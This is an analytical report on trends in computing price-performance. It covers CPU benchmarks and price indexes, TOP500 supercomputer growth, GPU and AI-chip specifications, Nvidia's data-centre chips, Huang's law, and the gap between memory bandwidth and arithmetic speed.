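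### A superexponential forecast from 2023

The LessWrong forum post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023) makes the unusually testable prediction that price-performance will rise roughly 1,000-fold by 2030, compared with 10-fold under ordinary exponential growth. The post added one point to Kurzweil's chart, AMD's RX 7600 gaming graphics card, which did 21.4 trillion FLOP/s at 32 bits and cost $269.99. The card was close to the old curve. The prediction comes from a double exponential fitted to that curve, which gave a doubling time of 0.93 years in 2023.

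According to the post, other analysts find slower rates because they look at a short period and a single technology, such as graphics processors, which is on the flattening part of its S-curve. On this view, a new technology will bring progress back up to the old curve, though the writer admits to not knowing what it will be.

A doubling time of 0.93 years gives a gain of about 185-fold over seven years, well short of the projected 1,000-fold. If the doubling time keeps shrinking at its average rate since 1900, taking Kurzweil's figure of three years for that date, the gain is still only about 220-fold. When a commenter asked how the curve could give 1,000-fold, the writer replied that it was "simply an eyeballed curve fit" and the projection a rough reading of the chart, but that a gain below 100-fold seemed unlikely.

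Even the 0.93-year doubling time implies about an eightfold gain from early 2023 to late 2025, but the AI chips that companies bought improved about 2.5-fold per dollar. That matches the alternative rate that the post rejected, tenfold growth in seven years.

The post tracks the best bargain on the market, while the sales figure is an average over what customers bought, so the two are not quite comparable. Those customers mostly chose expensive data-centre chips, whose prices include large profits, and they also paid for memory and fast connections between chips. The best bargain could have improved faster than the average purchase.

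The record before 2023 suggests that growth was slowing. A former chip designer pointed out in the comments that, in Wikipedia's list, the first 100-fold gain after 1997 took 6 years, the next took 9, and the one ending with the RX 7600 took 11, so the doubling time lengthened from 0.9 years to 1.4 and then 1.7. AI Impacts distrusted this list, so the exact figures may be wrong, but only a very large error would turn the slowdown into an acceleration.

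The writer also argued that prices can fall quickly even if chips do not get much faster, but this has a limit too. Nvidia's operating profit was $33 billion on revenue of $61 billion in the year to January 2024, so cutting prices until that profit was gone would have made its products about 2.2 times better value, a one-time gain. AMD, which made the bargain card, had an operating profit of only $0.4 billion on revenue of $23 billion in 2023, so it had almost no profit to give up.

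Number formats can also distort the test. The post's table compares an H100 at 8 bits with an Nvidia gaming card, the RTX 4090, which is listed at 83 trillion FLOP/s, also at 8 bits. A commenter noted that this is the card's general-purpose speed at 32 or 16 bits, and that its specialised circuits do about 660 trillion at 8 bits. Switching formats on this card produces an eightfold gain, as much as the forecast required from nearly three years of progress.

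A fair test would compare the RX 7600 with the card that offers the most 32-bit FLOP/s per inflation-adjusted dollar in 2026. At the forecast rate, performance per dollar would rise a little over ninefold in those three years. To match the forecast, a card costing about $270 in 2023 dollars would have to do around 200 trillion FLOP/s, or a card as fast as the RX 7600 would have to cost less than $30.

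## Benchmarks and price indexes for general-purpose processors

A benchmark measures how fast a chip runs a fixed set of programs, whereas the chip's specification gives the speed it could reach if all its arithmetic circuits were always busy. Specifications can be a poor guide to progress. Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, tracked performance well until about 2004, when heat stopped manufacturers from raising it. But Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) found in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* that benchmark scores for Intel's desktop processors still rose 29% a year from 2004 to 2013.

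The scores come from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit that writes tests for central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run ordinary software. Some tests work mainly with whole numbers, such as video compression, and others do floating-point work, such as weather prediction. SPEC publishes a "speed" score for finishing one task and a "rate" score for running many copies at once, which makes better use of chips with several cores, or processing units.

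Benchmarks have weaknesses too. SPEC relies on results that its member organisations submit, and Byrne and colleagues found scores for only 53% of Intel's desktop models from 2000 to 2013. SPEC also replaces its programs every few years, so analysts must link old and new scores through machines that ran both versions.

### The slowdown in single-processor speed

The best-known series appears in *Computer Architecture*, the standard textbook by John Hennessy and David Patterson. Its 2017 edition tracks the speed of leading processors on SPEC's integer programs.

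| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Decade multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years | 66× |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years | 7.9× |
| 2011–2015 | 12% | 6.1 years | 3.1× |
| From 2015 | 3.5% | 20 years | 1.4× |

By 2015 processors were about 18 times slower than they would have been if growth had stayed at 52%.

After Dennard scaling ended, extra cores were only a partial substitute for faster clocks. Amdahl's law gives the reason. If a fraction p of a program's work can run in parallel on n cores, then

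speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / n)

With p = 0.9, four cores run the program 3.1 times as fast as one core and sixteen run it 6.4 times as fast. No number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast, because a tenth of the work still has to run on one core.

*Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm 2021) confirms most of this slowdown with SPEC scores for Intel desktop chips. Integer speed rose 58% a year from 1995 to 2000, 33% from 2000 to 2004 and 17% from 2005 to 2012. Floating-point growth slowed less, from 64% to 34% and then 25%. But Flamm found almost no further slowdown from 2013 to 2016, when integer speed rose 17% a year. Hennessy and Patterson's 3.5% figure covers only two or three years, too short to establish a long-run rate.

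### Prices at constant quality

Economists also measure how fast the price of a chip of given quality falls. One method, the matched-model index, compares each model's price with its price in the previous period. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics used this method in its Producer Price Index (PPI) for microprocessors.

A hedonic index uses a regression to estimate how price depends on quality, so it can compare different models. Byrne and colleagues fitted this equation to each pair of neighbouring years:

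ln(price) = a + b × ln(SPEC score) + d × (0 in the first year, 1 in the second) + error

The coefficient b shows how steeply price rises with performance, and d is the change in log price for chips of equal performance. For 2008 and 2009, d was −0.83, so the price of a given level of performance fell by 56% (e^(−0.83) = 0.44). Linking the yearly changes gives the index.

The choice between a matched-model and a hedonic index began to matter when Intel largely stopped cutting the list prices of its existing chips. Within a year of launch, Intel reduced the price of every desktop chip introduced in 2000 and 2001, about 60% of those introduced from 2004 to 2009, and about 20% of those introduced from 2010 to 2012. If Intel keeps one chip at $300 and launches another that is 30% faster at the same price, a hedonic index falls, but a matched-model index doesn't change because it compares each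 chip only with itself.

Nobody outside Intel knows whether customers paid the list prices. Intel may have kept older chips expensive, or it may have given large buyers unpublished discounts. Either way, the list prices of older chips are misleading, so Byrne and colleagues preferred an index that uses only each chip's first four quarters on sale. The table gives average annual price declines.

| Index | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
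|---|---|---|---|
| Official index (PPI) | 48% | 26% | 6% |
| Hedonic, SPEC scores, early prices | 42% | 46% | 42% |
| Hedonic, SPEC scores, all prices | 40% | 42% | 27% |
| Hedonic, technical characteristics, early prices | 41% | 18% | 14% |

The official estimate of a 6% annual price decline is almost certainly too low. Average list prices for new chips fell 11% a year from 2000 to 2013, with no sign of slowing near the end. Because the chips were also getting faster, prices at constant quality must have fallen by more than 11% a year.

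The 42% figure for 2009–2013 is less reliable because it depends heavily on a 64% drop between 2010 and 2011. Declines in the other three years average 32%, and the last was only 22%.

### More speed for the same money

A yearly price fall of 42% would have given buyers 72% more speed per dollar each year if price had been proportional to speed, but faster chips carried a steep premium. In the regressions for 2009–2013, b is about 2.6, so a chip that was 10% faster cost about 28% more. The price of a given speed could therefore fall quickly while a fixed budget bought only slightly faster chips.

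The regressions also imply that, at a constant price, the logarithm of speed rises by −d / b a year.

| Period | Yearly price fall at constant speed | Yearly speed gain at constant price |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2004 | 42% | 51% |
| 2004–2009 | 46% | 28% |
| 2009–2013 | 42% | 23% |

Progress looks steady when measured by the price of a given speed, but seems to have slowed when measured by the speed available at a given price. A single year, 2000–2001, inflates the 51% figure, because this speed more than doubled that year. Excluding that year lowers the figure to 31%, so these data still show a slowdown, but a smaller one.

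Such figures are also easy to count twice. Pilz and colleagues cite a 42% yearly fall in price and a 29% yearly gain in performance as separate trends that increased performance per dollar, but the 42% already accounts for the performance gain.

### Flamm's case for a real slowdown

Flamm built a different hedonic index for Intel's desktop chips, based on characteristics such as clock speed, number of cores, memory and power use. Prices fell about 50% a year from the end of 2001 to early 2004, then 10% a year until January 2006 and 35% a year until January 2009. From late 2010 to mid-2014 they fell only 3.5% a year.

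He argues that a regression on speed alone can exaggerate price falls because it omits other features that affect a chip's production cost. In a market he simulated, prices fell by $10 at constant quality, but a regression that included only speed and time estimated a fall of $75.

The error arose because some of the simulated chips had a "turbo" feature that added little speed but a lot of cost. The regression attributed much of that cost to speed, so it overestimated how much more the faster chips of the second period should cost. It then counted the gap between the predicted and actual prices as a fall in price. The simulation shows that this bias is possible, but its size depends on numbers Flamm chose.

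Flamm's index probably errs in the other direction, understating how fast prices fell. It gives each family of chips its own constant, which absorbs the improvement when a new family offers more speed for the money, so the index doesn't fall. The index therefore depends mainly on price changes within existing families, and Intel had almost stopped changing those prices. This would explain why the index fell nearly as slowly as Flamm's matched-model index, which fell 2.3% a year from late 2010 to mid-2014.

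Retail prices are a partial check on Intel's list prices, because shops rather than Intel set them. In Flamm's data, retail prices fell 40% a year from the end of 2001 to early 2004, but only 16% a year from January 2009 to November 2010. This is evidence of a slowdown, although the series ends before Intel's list prices were flattest, and large computer makers may have paid less than shoppers.

Flamm's evidence from outside Intel's price list is stronger. Export prices for Korean DRAM fell 38% a year from 2005 to 2011, then rose about 2% a year until 2016. Manufacturing progress also slowed. Intel had introduced a new manufacturing process about every two years, but the next one after 2014 took more than five. He calculates that the unplanned part of this delay reduced the yearly fall in Intel's cost per transistor from 21% to under 10%.

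Much of this came too late to settle the argument about 2009–2013. Byrne and colleagues themselves noted that Intel's two-year cycle had ended in 2014 and that prices might fall more slowly as a result.

### Extending the series to 2022

In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) continued Nordhaus's work on the cost of computation. They matched SPEC scores to chip prices from websites, including archived copies of old price lists, and adjusted the prices for inflation. For graphics processors (GPUs), they used Epoch AI's data on 32-bit speed per dollar. They estimated separate rates for the periods before 2005, from 2005 to 2015 and after 2015.

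The paper labels its rates as percentages, but they are changes in base-10 logarithms multiplied by 100. Its average of 19.5 for CPUs in 2000–2005, for example, means costs fell 36% a year. The table converts all the rates to ordinary percentages.

| Yearly fall in the cost of computation | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs, integer rate | 44% | 22% | 11% |
| CPUs, integer speed | 22% | 13% | 5% |
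| CPUs, floating-point rate | 45% | 21% | 9% |
| CPUs, floating-point speed | 30% | 17% | a 15% rise |
| CPUs, average | 36% | 19% | 3% |
| GPUs | – | 28% (from 2006) | 17% |

The 3% average for recent CPUs depends on one odd result, the rising cost of floating-point speed. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy computing may have raised the price of chips that do this work well. Without the floating-point benchmark, the average fall after 2015 is 9% a year, still less than half the rate of the previous decade.

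Coyle and Hampton's CPU average for 2005–2015 is far below the 42–46% that Byrne and colleagues found, but much of the gap arises because the two studies measure different things. Coyle and Hampton divide a chip's price by its performance. A 19% fall in that ratio means 23% more performance per dollar, the same as the performance gain at constant price in Byrne and colleagues' regressions for 2009–2013. The exact match is a coincidence, since the chips and years differ, but the two studies conflict much less than their headline figures do.

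To combine CPUs and GPUs, Coyle and Hampton needed data on how much people used each. No such data existed, so they assumed that GPUs did 1% of computing in 2006 and that this share grew to either 5% or about 50% by the end of the series. The cost of computation fell by 4% a year after 2015 under the first assumption and by 17% under the second.

This assumption also affects when progress seems to have slowed. The working paper's abstract dates the slowdown to the mid-2010s "but not earlier". But in its regressions, the fall in CPU costs slowed significantly after 2005 on three of the four benchmarks, and the change was larger on average in 2005 than in 2015. If GPU use grew quickly, costs fell about 19% a year in 2005–2015 and 17% a year afterwards, so nearly all the slowing happened in 2005.

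*The cost of computing and the productivity puzzle* (Hampton, 2023) instead describes a slight slowdown around 2010 and a further one since 2015. The regressions cannot establish the date of a slowdown, because Coyle and Hampton chose the years 2005 and 2015 in advance and did not search for the best-fitting break.

Cloud computing, in which customers rent computers over the internet, also became cheaper. Hampton reports that its performance-adjusted price fell by more than 90% in a decade, or over 20% a year. That fall was uneven too. An earlier study by Coyle and David Nguyen found that prices dropped steeply when Microsoft entered the market in 2014 and then levelled off.

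### The TOP500 list of supercomputers

The TOP500 list has appeared twice a year since 1993. Its benchmark, High Performance Linpack, measures how fast each machine solves a large system of equations with 64-bit numbers.

Growth in the list's total speed has slowed, but accounts differ on when this began. The Next Platform (2015), a trade publication, reported that growth over the previous two years had been the slowest ever, which suggests the slowdown began around 2013. *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm*, also from that publication, dates the slowdown to 2008 and attributes it to the end of Dennard scaling.

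The combined performance of the TOP500 supercomputers grew 42% a year between November 2020 and November 2026, from 2.43 exaflop/s (2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s; TOP500, 2020) to 19.57 exaflop/s (Tom's Hardware, *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, 2026). It rose 31% in the last twelve months of that period, from 14.99 exaflop/s in November 2025 (TOP500, *Highlights*, 2026), but only 4.4% in the last six months.

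Even the 31% depends heavily on one machine. LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer that joined the list in June 2026 at 2.2 exaflop/s, supplied nearly half of the year's increase. If its owners had not submitted a result, the total would have grown about 16%.

The total also depends on how often owners replace their machines. The November 2026 list has 27 new systems, which TOP500 (2026) describes as the fewest ever by a wide margin. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that the list's organisers blame a shift in growth to AI data centres, most of which never appear on the list, rather than slower technical progress. The recent slowdown is therefore poor evidence that chips are improving more slowly.

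### How far the evidence applies to AI chips

SPEC's programs and Linpack, the main TOP500 benchmark, miss much of what makes AI chips fast. Amdahl's law limits SPEC's speed scores, because parts of the programs can't run in parallel, but this limit matters much less for neural networks. Linpack runs well in parallel, but it requires 64-bit numbers, and much of the silicon in AI chips is for shorter formats.

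A second TOP500 benchmark, HPL-MxP, shows how much the number format matters. It allows machines to do most of the calculation with shorter numbers and still reach the accuracy of the 64-bit method. A SoftBank supercomputer with Nvidia B200 chips runs HPL-MxP 24 times as fast as ordinary Linpack, while LineShine, which uses only CPUs, runs it 3.6 times as fast. LineShine is 16 times as fast as SoftBank's machine on ordinary Linpack, but only 2.4 times as fast on HPL-MxP.

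The 3.5% growth in single-processor speed is therefore very weak evidence about AI chips. The GPU prices in Coyle and Hampton's study are more relevant, and they show a milder slowdown, with the yearly fall in cost shrinking from 28% to 17%. But these figures cover only 32-bit arithmetic, so they leave out the gains from shorter formats.

General-purpose processors and AI chips are most alike in their manufacturing, because both need smaller and cheaper transistors. Flamm notes that Nvidia and AMD made their graphics processors with the same generation of manufacturing technology from 2011 to 2016, partly because the next generation offered little or no saving per transistor. A manufacturing slowdown therefore affects AI chips too, even though they can avoid many of the limits on ordinary software.

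## Specifications of graphics processors and AI chips

Manufacturers publish a peak speed for nearly every graphics processor and AI chip, so analysts can track progress without running a benchmark. Peak speed is calculated from the chip's design. Nvidia's K40, for example, has 960 units for 64-bit arithmetic, each of which can do one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. At 745 million cycles a second, its peak is 960 × 2 × 745 million, or 1.43 trillion FLOP/s.

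To estimate a trend, analysts collect the peak speeds, launch prices and power ratings of many chips and fit a straight line on a log scale. The resulting doubling times range from less than a year and a half to more than five years.

### Estimates from 2017 to 2023

Early estimates showed slow progress. AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) tracked the lowest market price of 32-bit computing speed, mostly among Nvidia and AMD graphics processors, and found a tenfold improvement every 10 to 16 years. As a check, AI Impacts used archived lists of the best-value cards from Passmark, a website that collects benchmark results, and got a tenfold improvement every 12 years. Neither series showed signs of slowing between 2011 and 2017, but both were much slower than the tenfold improvement every four years that AI Impacts gives for the preceding 25 years.

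The follow-up, AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), added 38,138 prices that online shops had charged for 352 cards, because buyers often pay more or less than the launch price. It also covered 16-bit arithmetic.

| Arithmetic | Years per tenfold gain, launch prices | Years per tenfold gain, shop prices | Growth per year, shop prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 12.5 | 17 | 15% |
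| 16-bit | 8 | 10 | 26% |
| 16-bit, including tensor cores | 4 | 4.5 | 67% |

Tensor cores are circuits that multiply small matrices in one step, and matrix multiplication is most of the computation in a neural network. Nvidia introduced them in 2017, and each first-generation core did 64 multiply-and-add operations per clock cycle. AI Impacts suspected that 16-bit arithmetic was only "catching up" as designers gave it a larger share of each chip. Growth from that source has to stop when designers can't give it any more of the chip. The 67% figure is also uncertain because the trend behind it is based on very few record-setting cards.

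In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI used a much larger sample of 470 graphics processors, which Nvidia, AMD and Intel released between 2006 and 2021. The rates in the table are for price-performance, at 32 bits unless stated otherwise.

| Sample | Chips | Doubling time in years (95% interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips | 470 | 2.46 (2.24–2.72) | 33% |
| Chips used in machine learning | 26 | 2.07 (1.54–3.13) | 40% |
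| Best value in each month | 57 | 2.95 (2.54–3.52) | 26% |
| Chips with a 16-bit speed | 91 | 2.30 (1.69–3.62) | 35% |

The chips used in machine learning seem to have improved fastest, but the interval for their rate includes the rate for all chips. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also note that AI researchers may simply have moved to better chips as their budgets grew, which would steepen the trend even if no product line had sped up. The best-value chips improved more slowly than the average. Over 15 years, the two rates imply a 34-fold gain for the best-value chips and a 68-fold gain for the average, so the ratio between them fell by about half. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu settled on a doubling time of about 2.5 years and thought anything below 2 or above 3 implausible.

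A year later, in *Trends in machine learning hardware*, Hobbhahn, Lennart Heim and Gökçe Aydos of Epoch AI compared 47 AI chips with 1,948 general graphics processors. The AI chips were faster, but speed at 32 bits doubled every 2.3 years in both groups.

Shorter number formats made a bigger difference. Compared with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip, peak speed was on average about 8 times as high for 16-bit numbers on tensor cores and 13 times as high for 8-bit numbers. At a doubling every 2.3 years, ordinary progress would take about 7 years to produce an 8-fold gain and 8.5 years to produce a 13-fold gain. The ratios were higher on the H100, at 15 and 30, partly because Nvidia had designed that chip around the shorter formats.

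The choice of format can also change which chip looks best. AMD's RX 7900 XTX gaming card offered the most 32-bit operations per dollar in Epoch AI's data, but at 4 bits Nvidia's RTX 4090 was about ten times better value.

### Nvidia's data-centre chips

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found much faster growth by following a single product line. They covered 102 chips, from the Tesla C870 of 2007 to the B300 of 2025, and left out gaming cards and other manufacturers' chips. Nvidia has over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, so this line is close to what most AI developers buy.

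| Quantity | Growth per year, all 102 chips | Doubling time | Growth per year, fastest chip of each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62% | 1.43 years | 69% |
| 32-bit speed | 51% | 1.67 years | 58% |
| 64-bit speed, chips with many 64-bit units | 40% | 2.05 years | 41% |
| 64-bit speed, chips with few | 20% | 3.79 years | – |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.29 years | 30% |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.41 years | 30% |
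| Launch price | 15% | 5.03 years | 23% |
| Power rating | 5% | 15 years | 9% |

The first row overstates progress in the usual sense, mainly because it leaves out price. The yearly leaders' launch prices ranged from $1,300 to $55,000, and their power ratings rose from 171 to 1,100 watts. Because prices rose, price-performance at 16 bits grew 41% a year across all the chips, well below the 62% growth in speed. It grew slightly more slowly for the yearly leaders, at about 38%, because their prices rose faster.

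Some of the growth also came from sacrificing performance in scientific computing. Nvidia's speed at the 64-bit precision used in that field peaked in 2022 with the H100. The B300 has so few 64-bit units that AMD's fastest chip of 2025 is 63 times as fast at that precision, although the two are nearly level at 16 bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues think Nvidia used the freed transistors for shorter number formats, which it can do only once.

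Growth in energy efficiency also depends on the number format. For the yearly leaders, 16-bit speed per watt grew 55% a year. Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* gives a lower rate for the leading chips of several manufacturers. Epoch AI's 2023 figure for AI chips at 32 bits is lower still, at 26% a year, or a doubling every 3 years.

### A jump in the middle of the trend

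The 16-bit series combines speeds from different kinds of hardware. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used the chips' 32-bit speeds for those years. From 2017, they used tensor-core speeds for chips that had tensor cores. Both choices are defensible because they reflect the fastest way to do 16-bit work on each chip, but they put a large one-time gain in the middle of the data.

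Splitting the fastest chips into periods in which they used the same kind of circuit shows the size of the jump. The table's figures for 2007 and 2025 come from Del Sozzo and colleagues. Those for 2016 and 2017 come from *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist. The 2016 chip's 16-bit speed was halved to give its 32-bit speed.

| Period | Circuits | Speed in trillion FLOP/s | Gain | Growth per year |
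|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2016 | ordinary, 32-bit | 0.35 to 10.6 | 30× | 46% |
| 2016–2017 | switch to 16-bit tensor cores | 10.6 to 125 | 12× | – |
| 2017–2025 | 16-bit tensor cores | 125 to 2,250 | 18× | 44% |

Speed grew at nearly the same rate before and after the jump, and only a little faster than a two-year doubling. The 62% rate comes from fitting one line across all three periods, which spreads the twelvefold jump over 18 years. These chips therefore show one leap between two fairly steady trends, and give little support to the idea that growth keeps getting faster. However, the exact rates depend on single chips. If the last period ended in 2024, when Nvidia launched the B200 with about the same 16-bit speed as the B300, the period's growth rate would rise to about 51%.

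### Why the estimates disagree

Rahman (2024) estimates in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that 16-bit speed grows by only 36% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues give two reasons for the gap between this figure and theirs. First, Epoch AI's database covers about 170 devices, many of them seldom used, and gives each the same weight as a chip that fills whole data centres. Second, Epoch AI fits separate trends for ordinary circuits and tensor cores, whereas Del Sozzo and colleagues combine the two because both compete for the same silicon.

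The second reason seems to matter more, at least at 32 bits. According to Epoch AI's chip table, the ordinary 32-bit circuits of the C870 could do 0.35 trillion FLOP/s in 2007, and those of the B300 can do about 80 trillion. That is a doubling every 2.3 years, the same as Epoch AI's rate, even though this comparison uses only Nvidia chips and runs to 2025. So neither the brand nor the period explains much. But the B300's tensor cores do 1,125 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers, 14 times as many as its ordinary circuits. They also round each number to 19 bits before multiplying, so the "32-bit" trend also includes a change of precision.

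Accounting for price removes most of the remaining disagreement. Martin Baily and colleagues, whose work Del Sozzo and colleagues discuss, found that the price of 32-bit speed fell about 24% a year, so a dollar bought about 32% more of it each year.

| Estimate, at 32 bits | Growth in speed per year | Growth in speed per dollar per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu | 35% | 33% |
| Epoch AI's later data | 28% | 30% |
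| Baily and colleagues | 23% | 32% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 51% | 31% |

Estimates of growth in speed range from 23% to 51%, but all four estimates of growth in price-performance lie between 30% and 33%. The speed and price of Nvidia's data-centre chips both rose faster than those of other chips.

The close agreement between these estimates is somewhat misleading. The studies share some of their data, and the two components that Baily and colleagues report, a 23% rise in speed and a 1% fall in price, combine to a gain of only 24%. Del Sozzo and colleagues did not adjust for inflation. US consumer prices rose about 2.5% a year over the period, so adjusting would raise their figure to about 35%.

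Price is the weakest part of these data. Nvidia rarely announces an official price for its best chips, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues found a launch price for only 68 of their 102 chips. For chips that customers can only rent, Epoch AI estimated a price from Google's cloud prices by assuming a 40% profit margin. A list of launch prices also gives a chip that sold in the millions the same weight as one that hardly sold. Epoch AI's newer price-performance series avoids this problem by averaging over the chips customers bought.

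### Huang's law

The fastest estimates come from Nvidia. According to Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on the company's blog, the magazine IEEE Spectrum was the first to name a law after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and chief executive. The law has no fixed definition, and its versions imply very different rates of progress.

| Version | Claimed gain | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|
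| Huang's original wording | 25× in 5 years | 1.90× |
| The Wall Street Journal, 2020 | more than 2× in 2 years | more than 1.41× |
| Dally, 2023 | 1,000× in 10 years | 2.0× |
| Huang, 2024 | 1,000× in 8 years | 2.4× |

The newspaper's version, which *There's a new law going on* quotes, implies only slightly faster growth than the usual form of Moore's law. Over ten years, Huang's original wording would give a 625-fold gain and the 2024 version about 5,600-fold, nine times as much.

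Dally's thousandfold gain is from the K20X of 2012, which can perform 3.94 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers, to the H100, which can perform 4,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers. He splits the gain into four factors.

| Factor | Gain | Growth per year | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number format, from 32 to 8 bits | 16× | 32% | 40% |
| Specialised instructions | 12.5× | 29% | 37% |
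| Manufacturing process, from 28 to 5 nanometres | 2.5× | 10% | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2× | 7% | 10% |
| All four | 1,000× | 100% | 100% |

**Number format.** In long multiplication, every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other, so multiplying numbers a quarter as long takes a sixteenth of the work. By Dally's figures, multiplying two 32-bit whole numbers takes 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and multiplying two 8-bit whole numbers takes 0.2, about a sixteenth as much.

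**Specialised instructions.** A chip uses about 30 picojoules to fetch and decode an instruction and collect its inputs. A single 16-bit multiply-and-add uses 1.5 picojoules, so this overhead accounts for 95% of the energy. One tensor-core instruction has the same overhead but does 110 picojoules' worth of arithmetic, which reduces the overhead's share to 21%. The 8-bit version reduces it to 16%.

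**Sparsity.** Recent Nvidia chips can double their peak speed by skipping zeros when at least two of every four neighbouring numbers in a network are zero. Developers have to prepare the network for this, and the method doesn't suit every task. Without this doubling, the gain over the decade is 500-fold.

The split is rough. On the H100, halving the number of bits from 16 to 8 doubles the speed rather than quadrupling it, because the chip also has to add and move numbers. Manufacturing probably contributed more than 2.5×. Transistor counts on the AI chips in Epoch AI's data doubled every 2.9 years, an 11-fold increase per decade, and designers built the new arithmetic circuits out of those transistors.

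Del Sozzo and colleagues object to any comparison across number formats. The 2024 claim compares 19 trillion operations a second at 16 bits with 20,000 trillion at 4 bits with sparsity. Removing sparsity divides the gain by 2, and adjusting for precision, assuming that each halving of the bits doubles speed, divides it by another 4. The remaining gain is about 130-fold in eight years, or 84% a year. The choice of period still inflates this rate, because it starts the year before tensor cores arrived.

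### Which gains can continue

Specialised instructions can bring little further gain, because overhead is already down to 16% of the energy. Removing all of it would let a chip do only 1.19 times as much work on the same power.

Number formats have more room to shrink, but they are close to the limit. Nvidia's chips went from 32 bits to 4 in three halvings, and only two more would bring them to a single bit, which can represent just two values. If each halving doubled the speed, those two would make the chips four times as fast. The gain could be somewhat larger, since the B300 is 3.1 times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, or zero if neural networks stop working well below 4 bits.

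Dally proposes using the remaining bits more effectively. Spacing the representable values logarithmically, so they are closer together near zero, cuts the worst rounding error of a 4-bit number from 33% to 9%. Giving every group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale also preserves accuracy. An Nvidia test chip with such scales did up to 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule with negligible loss of accuracy on a language model, compared with 9 trillion 8-bit operations for the H100. The test chip was tiny and ran at very low voltage, so a commercial chip would probably gain less. These methods make 4-bit arithmetic more useful, but they don't remove the one-bit limit.

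Sparsity could double speed again if three of every four numbers were zero, and networks would have to tolerate that.

Adding silicon is the easiest gain to repeat and the least impressive. The B300 is made of two large pieces of silicon joined together, because each is about as large as the manufacturing equipment allows. Its 16-bit speed is 2.3 times that of the H100, but each piece is only about 14% faster than the H100, which came out three years earlier. Nvidia made both chips with versions of the same manufacturing generation, so this comparison is unusually unfavorable. Still, a chip with twice the silicon costs more to make and uses more power, and it improves price-performance only if its price rises by a smaller percentage than its speed.

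Merritt reports that Dally expects Huang's law to continue through simpler number formats, more sparsity and better memory circuits. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that even the slower trends they found will last, because so much of the growth came from steps with diminishing returns. Their doubt is better supported, since another thousandfold gain would require replacements for the two largest factors, which together produced a 200-fold gain. None of Dally's proposals comes near that.

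### The memory gap

A chip can calculate only as fast as it receives data, and memory has improved much more slowly than arithmetic. Epoch AI found that the memory capacity and bandwidth of AI chips doubled about every 4 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues found shorter doubling times, of 3.3 to 3.4 years, partly because Nvidia's data-centre chips began using high-bandwidth memory in 2016. The bandwidth of this memory, which sits in stacks beside the processor, grew 27% a year, compared with 13% for the ordinary graphics memory in other chips.

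In the time it took to fetch one byte, the C870 could do about 4.5 operations at 32 bits, while the B300 can do about 290 at 16 bits. A program must therefore reuse each byte far more often than in 2007 to keep the chip's arithmetic units busy. Shorter formats offset part of this increase, because a 16-bit number takes up half as many bytes as a 32-bit one, but the operations needed per number fetched still rose from 18 to about 580.

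Multiplying large matrices allows this much reuse, which is why training can run at a good share of peak speed. Generating text for one user does not, because the chip uses each of the model's numbers for only one multiplication and one addition per word before it has to fetch the next. At 16 bits per number, the B300's bandwidth of 7.7 trillion bytes a second limits this work to 7.7 trillion operations a second, or 0.3% of its peak. Companies get around this limit by serving many users at once, so that the chip uses each number it fetches for all of them.

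### Is peak speed a fair measure?

Real programs never reach peak speed. Epoch AI cites typical speeds of 20% to 70% of peak for AI training and 5% to 20% for ordinary supercomputer work. Del Sozzo and colleagues add that Nvidia calculates peak speed from a boosted clock rate that a chip can sustain only briefly before it overheats.

The gap between peak and real speed affects estimates of growth rates less than estimates of levels. If programs always achieved 40% of peak speed, real speed would grow exactly as fast as peak speed. Even if the share fell from 50% to 40% over a decade, peak growth of 62% a year would still mean real growth of 59%. The trend would be far off only if the share changed a lot, which is most likely for memory-limited work.

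Peak speed also leaves out improvements in software, so it can understate progress. Dally reports that better software alone made Nvidia's A100 up to 2.5 times as fast on a standard set of AI training tests within two and a half years, with no change to its peak speed.

Comparisons between unlike designs are harder to defend. Groq's chips for running AI models keep their working memory on the processor itself and can move data about 20 times as fast as a B300. A ranking by FLOP/s does not reflect that advantage, and Groq's chips would score zero in a ranking by high-bandwidth memory because they have none. Measures of delivered performance, such as the Inference Performance Index in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, are meant to account for such differences.

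The main reasons to use peak speed are practical. It is available for every chip since 2007, while no AI benchmark covers the whole period, and it separates improvements in hardware from improvements in software. Del Sozzo and colleagues also value studying arithmetic, memory and power separately, which a benchmark score does not allow. A 2017 check by AI Impacts gives some support too, since peak speeds and Passmark's measured results led to similar trends.

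The best specification to follow therefore depends on the work. Peak speed is a reasonable guide for training large models, but bandwidth is a better one for work limited by memory. At the rates for Nvidia's data-centre chips, 16-bit speed grows about 127-fold over a decade, while bandwidth grows less than 8-fold.

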